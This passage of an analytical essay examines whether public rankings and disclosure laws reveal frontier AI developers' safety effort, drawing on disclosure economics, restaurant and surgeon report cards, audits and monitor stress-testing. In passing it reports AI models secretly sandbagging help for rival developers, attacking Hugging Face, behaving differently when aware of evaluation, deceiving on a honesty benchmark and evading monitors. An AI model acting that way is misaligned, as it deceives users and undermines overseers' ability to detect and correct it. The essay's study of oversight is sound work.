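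The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent and OpenAI 33, the median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied its rivals' best provision for each criterion would score 54 per cent.

Anthropic's one-point lead depends on how much each category counts towards the total. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scored slightly higher on treating them and much higher on governance (49 per cent against 35). OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19 per cent of the total, instead of 25, and the other categories shared the rest equally.

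The Emirati company G42 came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. This did not necessarily bias the scoring, but a company that knows what the scorers look for can include it in its document, whether or not it tests its models well.

Developers could earn credit for promising to use interpretability under "assurance processes", which are meant to provide positive evidence that a model is safe when security and safeguards aren't enough. The study found little of substance there. On loss of control, companies mostly described open research directions. The scores cover only frameworks, so a developer that examined the internals of every release candidate without having promised to would get no credit for it.

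### Scoring disclosure itself

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* comes closest to measuring what a disclosure law would change. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information they disclose, such as the sources of their training data or the water they used. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but part of the fall may come from a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made some others stricter.

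In this ranking, IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14. IBM isn't at the frontier, so a customer looking for the most careful frontier developer can't just choose the top-ranked company. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, which is small by frontier standards. The companies thought to use the most computing power to train their models disclosed the least about how much they used.

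Five of the 100 indicators make up the topic called Risks. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results at release. Google didn't get it, which fits with its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. IBM was the only developer to publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

No indicator mentions interpretability. The one closest to measuring safety effort covers how a company divides its computing power among the teams that build and release the model. Companies earn the point for disclosing the division, so a company that disclosed giving its safety team nothing would score higher on this indicator than one that secretly gave the team a third.

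The scores also depend on how thoroughly companies and researchers gather the relevant information. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's and xAI's. For those six, the researchers also ran an AI agent, which found relevant information they had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. After companies saw their first scores and could respond, the average rose by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company can therefore score low because public information was overlooked.

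### The same five companies in three rankings

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in all three rankings. The transparency column below shows each company's average score across 15 topics, which differs slightly from its total score out of 100.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | Framework scores | Transparency, average of topics | Transparency, Risks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
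| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 52% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 38% | 60% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 37% | 20% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 17% | 0% |

Anthropic is always first and xAI always last, but the three companies between them come in a different order each time. A rank correlation expresses this as a number, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If *d* is the difference between a company's places in two rankings of *n* companies, then

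correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The AI Safety Index differs from each of the other two rankings only in the order of two adjacent companies, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with each. Two random orders of five companies would agree at least that well about 4 per cent of the time. The correlation between the framework scores and the transparency scores is 0.7, and random orders would agree at least that well about 12 per cent of the time.

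This agreement probably isn't luck, but it supports the rankings less than it appears to, because they aren't independent. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, and its own reviewers did only the grading. All three groups also rely heavily on what the companies write about themselves, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well in all three rankings. Because readers can't distinguish effort from candour using published reports, the rankings can agree and still all be wrong about effort.

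### Why the rankings differ

Corporate sustainability ratings have a similar problem. The agencies that sell them to investors often disagree about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon split this disagreement into three parts. Scope is which topics an agency includes, measurement is how it assesses a company on a given topic, and weight is how much each topic counts. They found that measurement contributed the most to the disagreement and weight the least.

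Among AI developers, a difference in scope between the two indexes explains at least one of the swaps in rank. The transparency index covers training data, model access and products as well as risks, and Google scores slightly higher than OpenAI overall. On the Risks topic alone, OpenAI scores 60 per cent and Google 20, which puts them in the same order as in the AI Safety Index.

Differences in scope also explain much of a larger disagreement about Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They explain that other rankings count work such as safety research and model cards, while theirs counts only what a framework commits the company to. Meta's framework described concrete threat scenarios and made firmer promises about monitoring after release. Google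 DeepMind's framework relied more on wording that leaves the company free to decide later.

But scope can't fully explain the difference. The Safety Frameworks domain of the AI Safety Index has much the same scope as SaferAI's study, and its reviewers still graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-). They may have judged the same wording differently, which would be a difference in measurement. Weight could also explain the different order, because Google DeepMind would have overtaken Meta in SaferAI's study if the treatment of risks had counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter. Or the companies may have changed, since both had published new versions of their frameworks by the time the institute's reviewers read them in June 2026.

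Five companies are too few to calculate how much each cause contributes. I would guess that differences in scope explain most of the disagreement, but SaferAI's and the institute's scores for frameworks differ even where their scope is nearly the same.

 

If scope is the main cause, averaging the three rankings wouldn't help measure safety effort, because none of them is designed to measure it.

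Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's general opinion of a company influences its scores on particular topics. The same could happen here, since the institute's reviewers and SaferAI's researchers knew whose documents they were reading. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index. It may deserve to, but some reviewers may also have read its documents more generously because of its reputation, or more harshly because they expected more. The institute could test for this by having a few reviewers grade some of the evidence with the names removed, although many would recognise the companies anyway.

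### What the Future of Life Institute concedes

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. It also says it couldn't independently verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and accepts that this may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture.

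That last choice is sensible for anyone who has to produce grades, but it affects what the grades mean. It is easy to check whether a company has a whistleblowing policy and harder to check how carefully its staff test a model, though careful testing may be a better sign of how responsibly the company behaves.

Developers are also harder to compare across countries. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese companies often deal with officials through filings and draft standards, while American ones publish voluntary commitments. An F for a Chinese developer may therefore partly reflect where it reports rather than what it does, but outsiders can't give it credit for tests they can't see.

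### The case for imperfect rankings

The people who make these rankings don't claim to measure effort precisely. Stelling and colleagues argue that public scoring shows companies what is feasible, identifies specific gaps, and gives regulators, investors and campaigners information they can use. The Future of Life Institute wants to hold companies to what they have said. On this view, a ranking is useful if it exposes missing frameworks and broken promises, even if the exact order is unreliable.

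The argument works well for missing frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and hadn't done so, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). As of June 2026, the institute still found no framework from either. Readers can check this without weighing indicators or guessing at internal practice, and a company can easily correct the record if the finding is wrong.

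Overall grades can obscure whether a developer has published a safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but received a D- for Safety Frameworks, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. xAI has published one and received a D, just one step higher. Readers would learn more from a list of which developers have published a framework.

Outsiders can show that a company broke a promise only if the promise was specific. Most of the frameworks in SaferAI's study used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. SaferAI gives firm wording a higher score, which encourages companies to make promises that outsiders can check. But SaferAI scores frameworks without checking whether companies follow them, so xAI lost no points for releasing Grok 4 without the model card it had promised.

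The point about feasibility is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on how the companies rank or which tries hardest. If one developer commits to a measure, its rivals can't easily claim that the measure is impractical. SaferAI's figures support this argument, since a framework made of the best existing provisions would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The evidence behind the grades is therefore more useful than the grades themselves for judging a developer's testing. The institute's grading sheets list which dangerous abilities each company tested for, what tools and safeguards it used in the tests, and which outsiders took part. They have no row for whether the company examined the internals of the model it released. The institute could add one with a few more survey questions, which would give readers their first direct comparison on the practice Amodei wanted companies to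 disclose.

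## Whether public comparison makes developers safer

A question about interpretability from the Future of Life Institute would give developers a reason to do more of it only if somebody rewarded a good answer. Amodei doesn't say who that would be. The obvious candidates are customers, staff, investors, regulators and courts, who differ in what they can see and what they want.

### Who would reward a better report

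Most of the danger described in a system card falls on people other than the customers who read it. Unlike a diner who risks their own health by picking a dirty restaurant, a bank that buys access to an AI model bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon. The bank may understand the card perfectly and still choose the cheaper or more capable model. People react faster to disclosures that affect them directly. When Anthropic revealed that Claude Fable 5 would secretly give worse help to anyone building rival models, critics got the company to drop the secrecy within 48 hours.

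Staff know far more than the card contains, and they can resign or report a violation. But someone choosing between job offers from two developers has to rely on public documents and reputation. Investors have some interest in safety because they want to avoid lawsuits, but they also lose money when a release is delayed. Regulators receive confidential summaries, though the state laws don't let them stop a release. Courts can obtain internal records, usually after something has gone wrong. Customers would therefore learn the most from public disclosure, but they may have the least reason to act on it.

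### Why silence might give a firm away

Economic theory gives more reason for optimism. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that firms may reveal their quality even when no law requires it, because buyers take silence as bad news. Suppose firms A, B and C have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Buyers know the three scores but not which firm has which, so they value a silent firm at the average of the scores not yet disclosed.

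| Who has disclosed | What buyers think a silent firm is worth | Who gains by disclosing next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | A, which goes from 60 to 90 |
| A | 45 | B, which goes from 45 to 60 |
| A and B | 30 | Nobody, since buyers already know C's score |

Economists call this process unravelling. It requires each firm to know its score and be able to prove it at no cost. Buyers must also know that the score exists, agree that higher is better, and assume the worst when a firm doesn't disclose it. Sellers in real markets often stay silent, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons as one of three key theoretical issues in its review of the field.

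The drawbacks of disclosure alone can stop the process. Suppose a firm loses the equivalent of 20 points by publishing a report, because rivals copy its methods or lawyers quote from it. A still discloses and ends up with 70. B would end up with 40 by disclosing, less than the 45 it gets by saying nothing. So B and C both stay silent, and buyers can't tell them apart.

Unravelling also fails if some firms don't know their own score. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits this point to Dye (1985), who showed that sellers of poor goods can then hide among sellers who have no information. Suppose scores of 90, 60 and 30 are equally common, and half of all firms have never run the test. Firms that scored 90 or 60 publish. For every silent firm that scored 30, there are three untested firms, whose average quality is 60. Buyers therefore value a silent firm at (30 + 3 × 60) ÷ 4 = 52.5,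 so a firm that scored 30 gains 22.5 points by staying silent.

A developer whose system card doesn't mention the model's internals can hide in the same way. Amodei's rule would help by requiring the developer to state whether it had examined them.

Buyers may also be too trusting when a developer discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when the sender revealed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers not to be suspicious, and on average those expectations were correct.

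People who buy AI models seldom get that kind of feedback, because a company can withhold a worrying result for years without anyone tracing an accident to it. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Rankings can help, for example when reviewers give an F to a company that publishes no risk tests.

Assuming the worst also has a drawback. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done any safety testing. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, buyers should have treated the model as untested or worse. That would have been too harsh, since Google did publish results later. But companies have little reason to publish on time if buyers give every late report the benefit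 of the doubt.

### Restaurant grades

Supporters of disclosure laws have relied heavily on the example of restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Officials had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show customers the results.

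Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) used inspection records, confidential sales-tax data and hospital admissions to estimate that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before grading, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in 5 per cent more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent, which suggests that kitchens had become cleaner and inspectors hadn't just become more lenient. Some cities in the county at first let restaurants choose whether to display the grade, and hygiene improved almost as much there. That fits the unravelling theory, although Jin and Leslie caution that these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

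The finding on illness now looks doubtful. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added records of reported illnesses. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades. In 1998, reported salmonella fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles County and by 41 per cent in Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When they applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent effect.

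In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They found that illness had clearly declined in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could explain part of the fall in 1998, but reported salmonella was already declining in both Los Angeles and Orange County in 1996, before anyone had voted for grades.

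Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. We therefore still have evidence that customers paid attention to the grades and that scores improved, but much less evidence that the food became safer. Scores can rise without any change in food safety. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. AI developers have more opportunity than restaurants to produce inflated or inconsistent results, because they mostly test their own models.

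The form of a disclosure also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a San Francisco project that put hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12 per cent relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert that appeared only for the worst restaurants, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. An AI equivalent would be a short public list of developers that released a model without reporting any risk tests.

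### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Unlike restaurants, which have little control over who their inspectors or customers are, surgeons can choose their patients. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and it added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see signs of illness that the data didn't include, so a surgeon could improve their published record by turning away the riskiest patients. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

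Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, measuring illness by patients' hospital costs and days in hospital over the previous year. After the report cards, illness among bypass patients in the two states fell by about 4 to 5 per cent relative to other states. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't select because they arrive as emergencies, showed no such change.

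Surgeons performed more bypass operations, but only on healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. The evidence on deaths was mixed. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

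Several earlier studies had found that New York's report cards greatly improved care. Most looked only at patients who had the operation, so they missed patients surgeons had turned away. A surgeon's death rate can fall because the surgeon operates better or because the patients most likely to die no longer get surgery, and the published rate doesn't show which happened.

Dranove and colleagues add that weaker surgeons have the most to gain from avoiding sicker patients, because they do almost as well as good surgeons on easy cases. Careless AI developers probably have the most to gain from avoiding hard tests, because they will look similar to careful developers if both report only tests that almost any model would pass.

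### The incentive not to look

An AI developer has more freedom than a surgeon to choose what goes into its record. It can make its report look better without changing the model by leaving out a test it expects the model to fail, running a milder version, or ending an investigation when problems start to turn up.

A disclosure law can even make this worse. Suppose a law requires every firm in the example with scores of 90, 60 and 30 to publish its score or admit that it hasn't tested. Buyers then know that an untested firm isn't hiding a result, so they value it at 60, the average. A firm that tests is also valued at 60 on average, but it has to pay for the test. Without the law, a firm that scored 30 could keep quiet and be valued at 52.5, the same as an untested firm. Firms that tested would therefore be valued at 67.5 on average, 15 more than firms that didn't.

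Real companies have other reasons to test. They can fix the problems they find, and an accident could harm them far more than an embarrassing report. Buyers may also suspect that a company skipped a test because it had guessed the result, and rate it lower. But Amodei's proposal has this weakness, because it relies on buyers, staff and others to penalise a company that answers "none".

Anthropic has felt some of this kind of pressure. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, finding a dangerous ability in a model could oblige the company to slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, later said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he thought Anthropic hadn't made unreasonable judgements as a result (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). The pressure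 came from the promised slowdown and would have existed even if Anthropic had published nothing.

A missing test can affect a company's obligations. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Critics thought this classification triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, but acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for it. On OpenAI's reading of the framework, a better test could only have added to its duties, though nothing suggests that it avoided building one on purpose.

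Interpretability may create a stronger incentive of this kind. When a transcript shows a model deleting the wrong files, the deletion looks like a mistake. It looks worse if the developer also reports that the model internally represented the deletion as forbidden. California's suit against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's own account of its failures, and a finding like this would be even more useful to a plaintiff. A company can avoid having such a finding by never examining the model's internals.

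### What AI developers have changed

More developers now publish safety frameworks, but the Seoul summit and SB 53 probably contributed more to this than rankings did. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had accepted. Public criticism from the people who make the rankings may have led some companies to publish sooner, but not Mistral or Z.ai.

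Timely system cards are a similar case. Some people defended the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by arguing that the White House commitments didn't require a report to come out with the model. SB 53 does require this. On 12 February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher, of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published any new evaluations.

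A spokesperson answered that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that people had been using the new model for seven days without a report on it. If she is right, neither the law nor the prospect of criticism made Google publish on time.

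Public comparison probably didn't cause the white-box sections in Anthropic's system cards to get longer, because the main rankings don't require them. Amodei tells competitors that they should invest in interpretability too if they don't want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from it. If they do, they may be responding to demand for explainable products, whether or not a law requires disclosure.

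Competition has also weakened safety commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the central promise to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

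Two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, though its policy didn't require that. But outsiders had lost a way to predict what the company would do when caution conflicted with its business interests. The change did little to hurt Anthropic in the rankings, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave it the best grade for safety frameworks that summer. Because a ranking compares companies with one another, a leader far ahead of its rivals can relax a commitment and stay in first place.

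The law may also have weakened one set of commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this document is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and lists risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic thus kept its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy and gave the state a vaguer document to enforce. This was probably prudent legally, because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

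xAI's framework included a rule that outsiders could check. It wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. The threshold may have led xAI to make the later model more honest, or just to make it do better on MASK. One score can't show which.

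Incidents have produced some of the most abrupt changes. OpenAI paused some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk after problems in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Public comparison, by contrast, has most clearly affected what companies disclose. For example, companies raised their initial scores in the 2025 transparency index by supplying or pointing to more information. The added disclosure is useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean they tested their models any better.

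### Learning from other companies

Amodei also claims that disclosure lets companies learn from each other. This claim avoids many of these difficulties, because a developer can copy a good test whether or not customers notice.

Developers use tests from outside their own companies. OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology questions on o3, and Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench, which METR had also used. Research methods spread between companies too. Amodei writes that Anthropic found a use for sparse autoencoders "in parallel with others", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own work on them. When Google DeepMind's team reported that a simple probe beat its autoencoders at spotting harmful requests, other developers could avoid relying on autoencoders for that task. A company concerned only with its ranking might not have published that result.

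It is harder to show that a developer has adopted a rival's pre-release test. Nanda's praise for Anthropic's steering experiments on evaluation awareness shows that a competitor learned from the work, but not that Google ran the same experiment on a Gemini model before releasing it. A developer could settle such questions with one sentence in its system card naming the source of each test. A list of borrowed tests would be direct evidence for Amodei's claim.

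Developers would learn most from details that tend to be left out of a ranking or count against the developer that discloses them, such as which control directions to use when steering a model, which probes gave false alarms, and which problems a method missed. Developers could share the most sensitive details privately, which would help other developers learn but wouldn't help the public compare developers.

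Companies can also learn bad habits from each other. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its rivals learned that a leading developer could skip one.

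## What outside checks add to disclosure

A developer that picks its own tests and writes its own report controls almost every figure an outsider could use to compare it with a rival. Outside checks take away some of that control, but each supplies a different piece of missing information. For example, to tell apart the four invented firms with similar reports, a reader had to know both how well each firm searched and how much of its findings it reported.

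| Check | What it settles | Comparison it allows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body runs the same test on every model | Whether scores are comparable | Which model does better or worse on that test | How hard each developer searched |
| Audit of records | Whether the report matches what the developer did and found | Which developers report accurately | Problems the developer never found |
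| White-box access for outsiders | Whether interpretability findings replicate | Whose published findings hold up | Whose models are safer |
| Planted problems | The share of such problems that testers find | Whose testers find more | Whether they find natural problems as often |
| Whistleblowers and incident reports | Some of what the developer left out | Which developers omitted a known problem | Omissions that nobody revealed |

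### The same test for every model

If one body tests every model with the same tools, number of attempts and scoring rule, differences in the scores don't come from differences in method. Government institutes come closest to this. In December 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes published results from their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and compared it with other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Readers couldn't have made that comparison from the two companies' system cards. But the institutes had limited time, and OpenAI took part voluntarily.

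A shared test compares models, so it can't show which developer tried harder. It may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, adds that many risks depend on the company as well as the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. Two models could get identical scores just before release even if one developer had left its agents unmonitored for months.

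### Checking the records

An auditor of records compares what a developer published with the logs and internal documents behind it. Suppose a developer ran 2,000 tests and left the worst 5 per cent out of its results. An auditor who picks 60 runs at random from the full log and looks for them in the results has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one omission (1 − 0.95^60). The auditor needs access to the original log, because sampling from a list that already lacks those runs would never reveal an omission.

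METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In the pilot, METR (2025) saw another Anthropic team's internal critique of the report and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 hadn't crossed an autonomy threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions its assessment would depend on, but couldn't publish the answers. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged whether Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were sound. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on evidence from its previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report.

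Those reviews started from a case that Anthropic had written, but METR did more of its own analysis in a later assessment. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff that interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

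METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's own benchmark index, METR estimated 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The two figures are compatible, since 1.7 falls within METR's 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but only someone with access to the unreleased models' scores could have calculated METR's figure.

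METR also disagreed with Anthropic's interpretation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who only checked whether Anthropic had copied its figures correctly wouldn't have raised this.

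Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to speed up too. His reason is plausible, but the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less reason to flatter the company and could publish a list of important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss.

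The word "audited" can therefore cover anything from reading a document to spending months inside a company. To distinguish these audits, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent auditing of AI developers, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. AVERI recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. If companies had to state the level of each audit, readers could tell when two "audited" system cards deserve different amounts of trust.

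Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to auditing a claim such as "the risk is low", but it matters much less for "we ran 2,000 trials on the final version and changed nothing afterwards", which an auditor can check against the log. Amodei's original proposal mostly requires claims of the second kind.

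### Repeating the interpretability work

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access. With white-box access, auditors can attack a model more effectively, study its internals, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also argues that auditors should see the training data, code and internal test results, so that they can examine how the company developed the model and design better tests.

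White-box access would let outsiders check whether an interpretability result depends on choices the developer made. For example, when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, misbehaviour rose only slightly. An outside team could repeat the experiment on the final version, using its own prompts to find the relevant directions and its own meaningless directions for comparison. If misbehaviour then rose sharply, readers would know not to rely on the original result. The team would need only software for reading and changing activations on the company's computers, not a copy of the weights.

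Among the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire has the most clearly described white-box role. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training runs, and will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The work may well make the models safer, but an outsider who helps to train a model isn't well placed to assess it independently afterwards. Judging by its description of the project, OpenAI also hasn't asked Goodfire to replicate any published claim.

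Even full replication would not make some comparisons between developers possible. One developer might publish a single modest finding that is confirmed, while another publishes twenty, five of which fail to replicate. The second would look less reliable even though it had given other researchers fifteen sound results.

### Planting problems from outside

A developer can measure how often its testers find flaws by planting some in its own model, but it has a reason to plant easy ones. An outside body could choose the flaws instead and keep them secret from the testers. To compare two developers, it would have to plant the same flaws in both developers' models by the same training method, since the method strongly affects how hard a flaw is to find.

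Outsiders could also use planted problems to measure candour. Suppose a developer had to report all its testers' findings before learning which problems were planted. If the testers found 40 of 50 planted problems and the developer reported 10, a reader would see only the 10, but an auditor with access to the testers' notes would see that it had withheld 30. This requires both planting problems and auditing the notes, and it would work only if the developer couldn't recognise the planted problems.

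So far, outsiders have come closer to this with monitoring than with pre-release tests. OpenAI says METR recently helped it stress-test its monitors, the systems meant to detect misconduct by its models, and that the two have provisionally agreed to do another assessment. Publishing the share of attacks that monitors miss would help readers interpret figures such as Anthropic's one blocked action in 47,000. Readers could also make limited comparisons between companies if METR used equally difficult attacks on each company's monitors.

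### What staff and incidents reveal

Auditors can miss whatever a company never wrote down or keeps where they can't look. Staff may know some of it, for instance that a manager cut a test short. Incidents reveal model behavior that nobody had planned to test for.

An incident report is most useful when a reader can compare it with the system card. If the card doesn't mention the behaviour, either the developer knew about it and left it out, or its tests missed it. To tell which, an investigator needs dates and internal messages as well as a description of the incident. METR proposed in July 2026 that outsiders should investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the investigators would read transcripts, interview employees, and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.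 By October, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research had documented the Hugging Face attack in this way, and METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents.

Neither source of information supports a ranking. A company may have no whistleblowers because it has nothing to hide or because its staff are afraid to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would make the absence of complaints less reassuring.

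### Have the embedded evaluators started?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same promise. Such evaluators could read the records, talk to staff and test models long before release, combining several of the checks.

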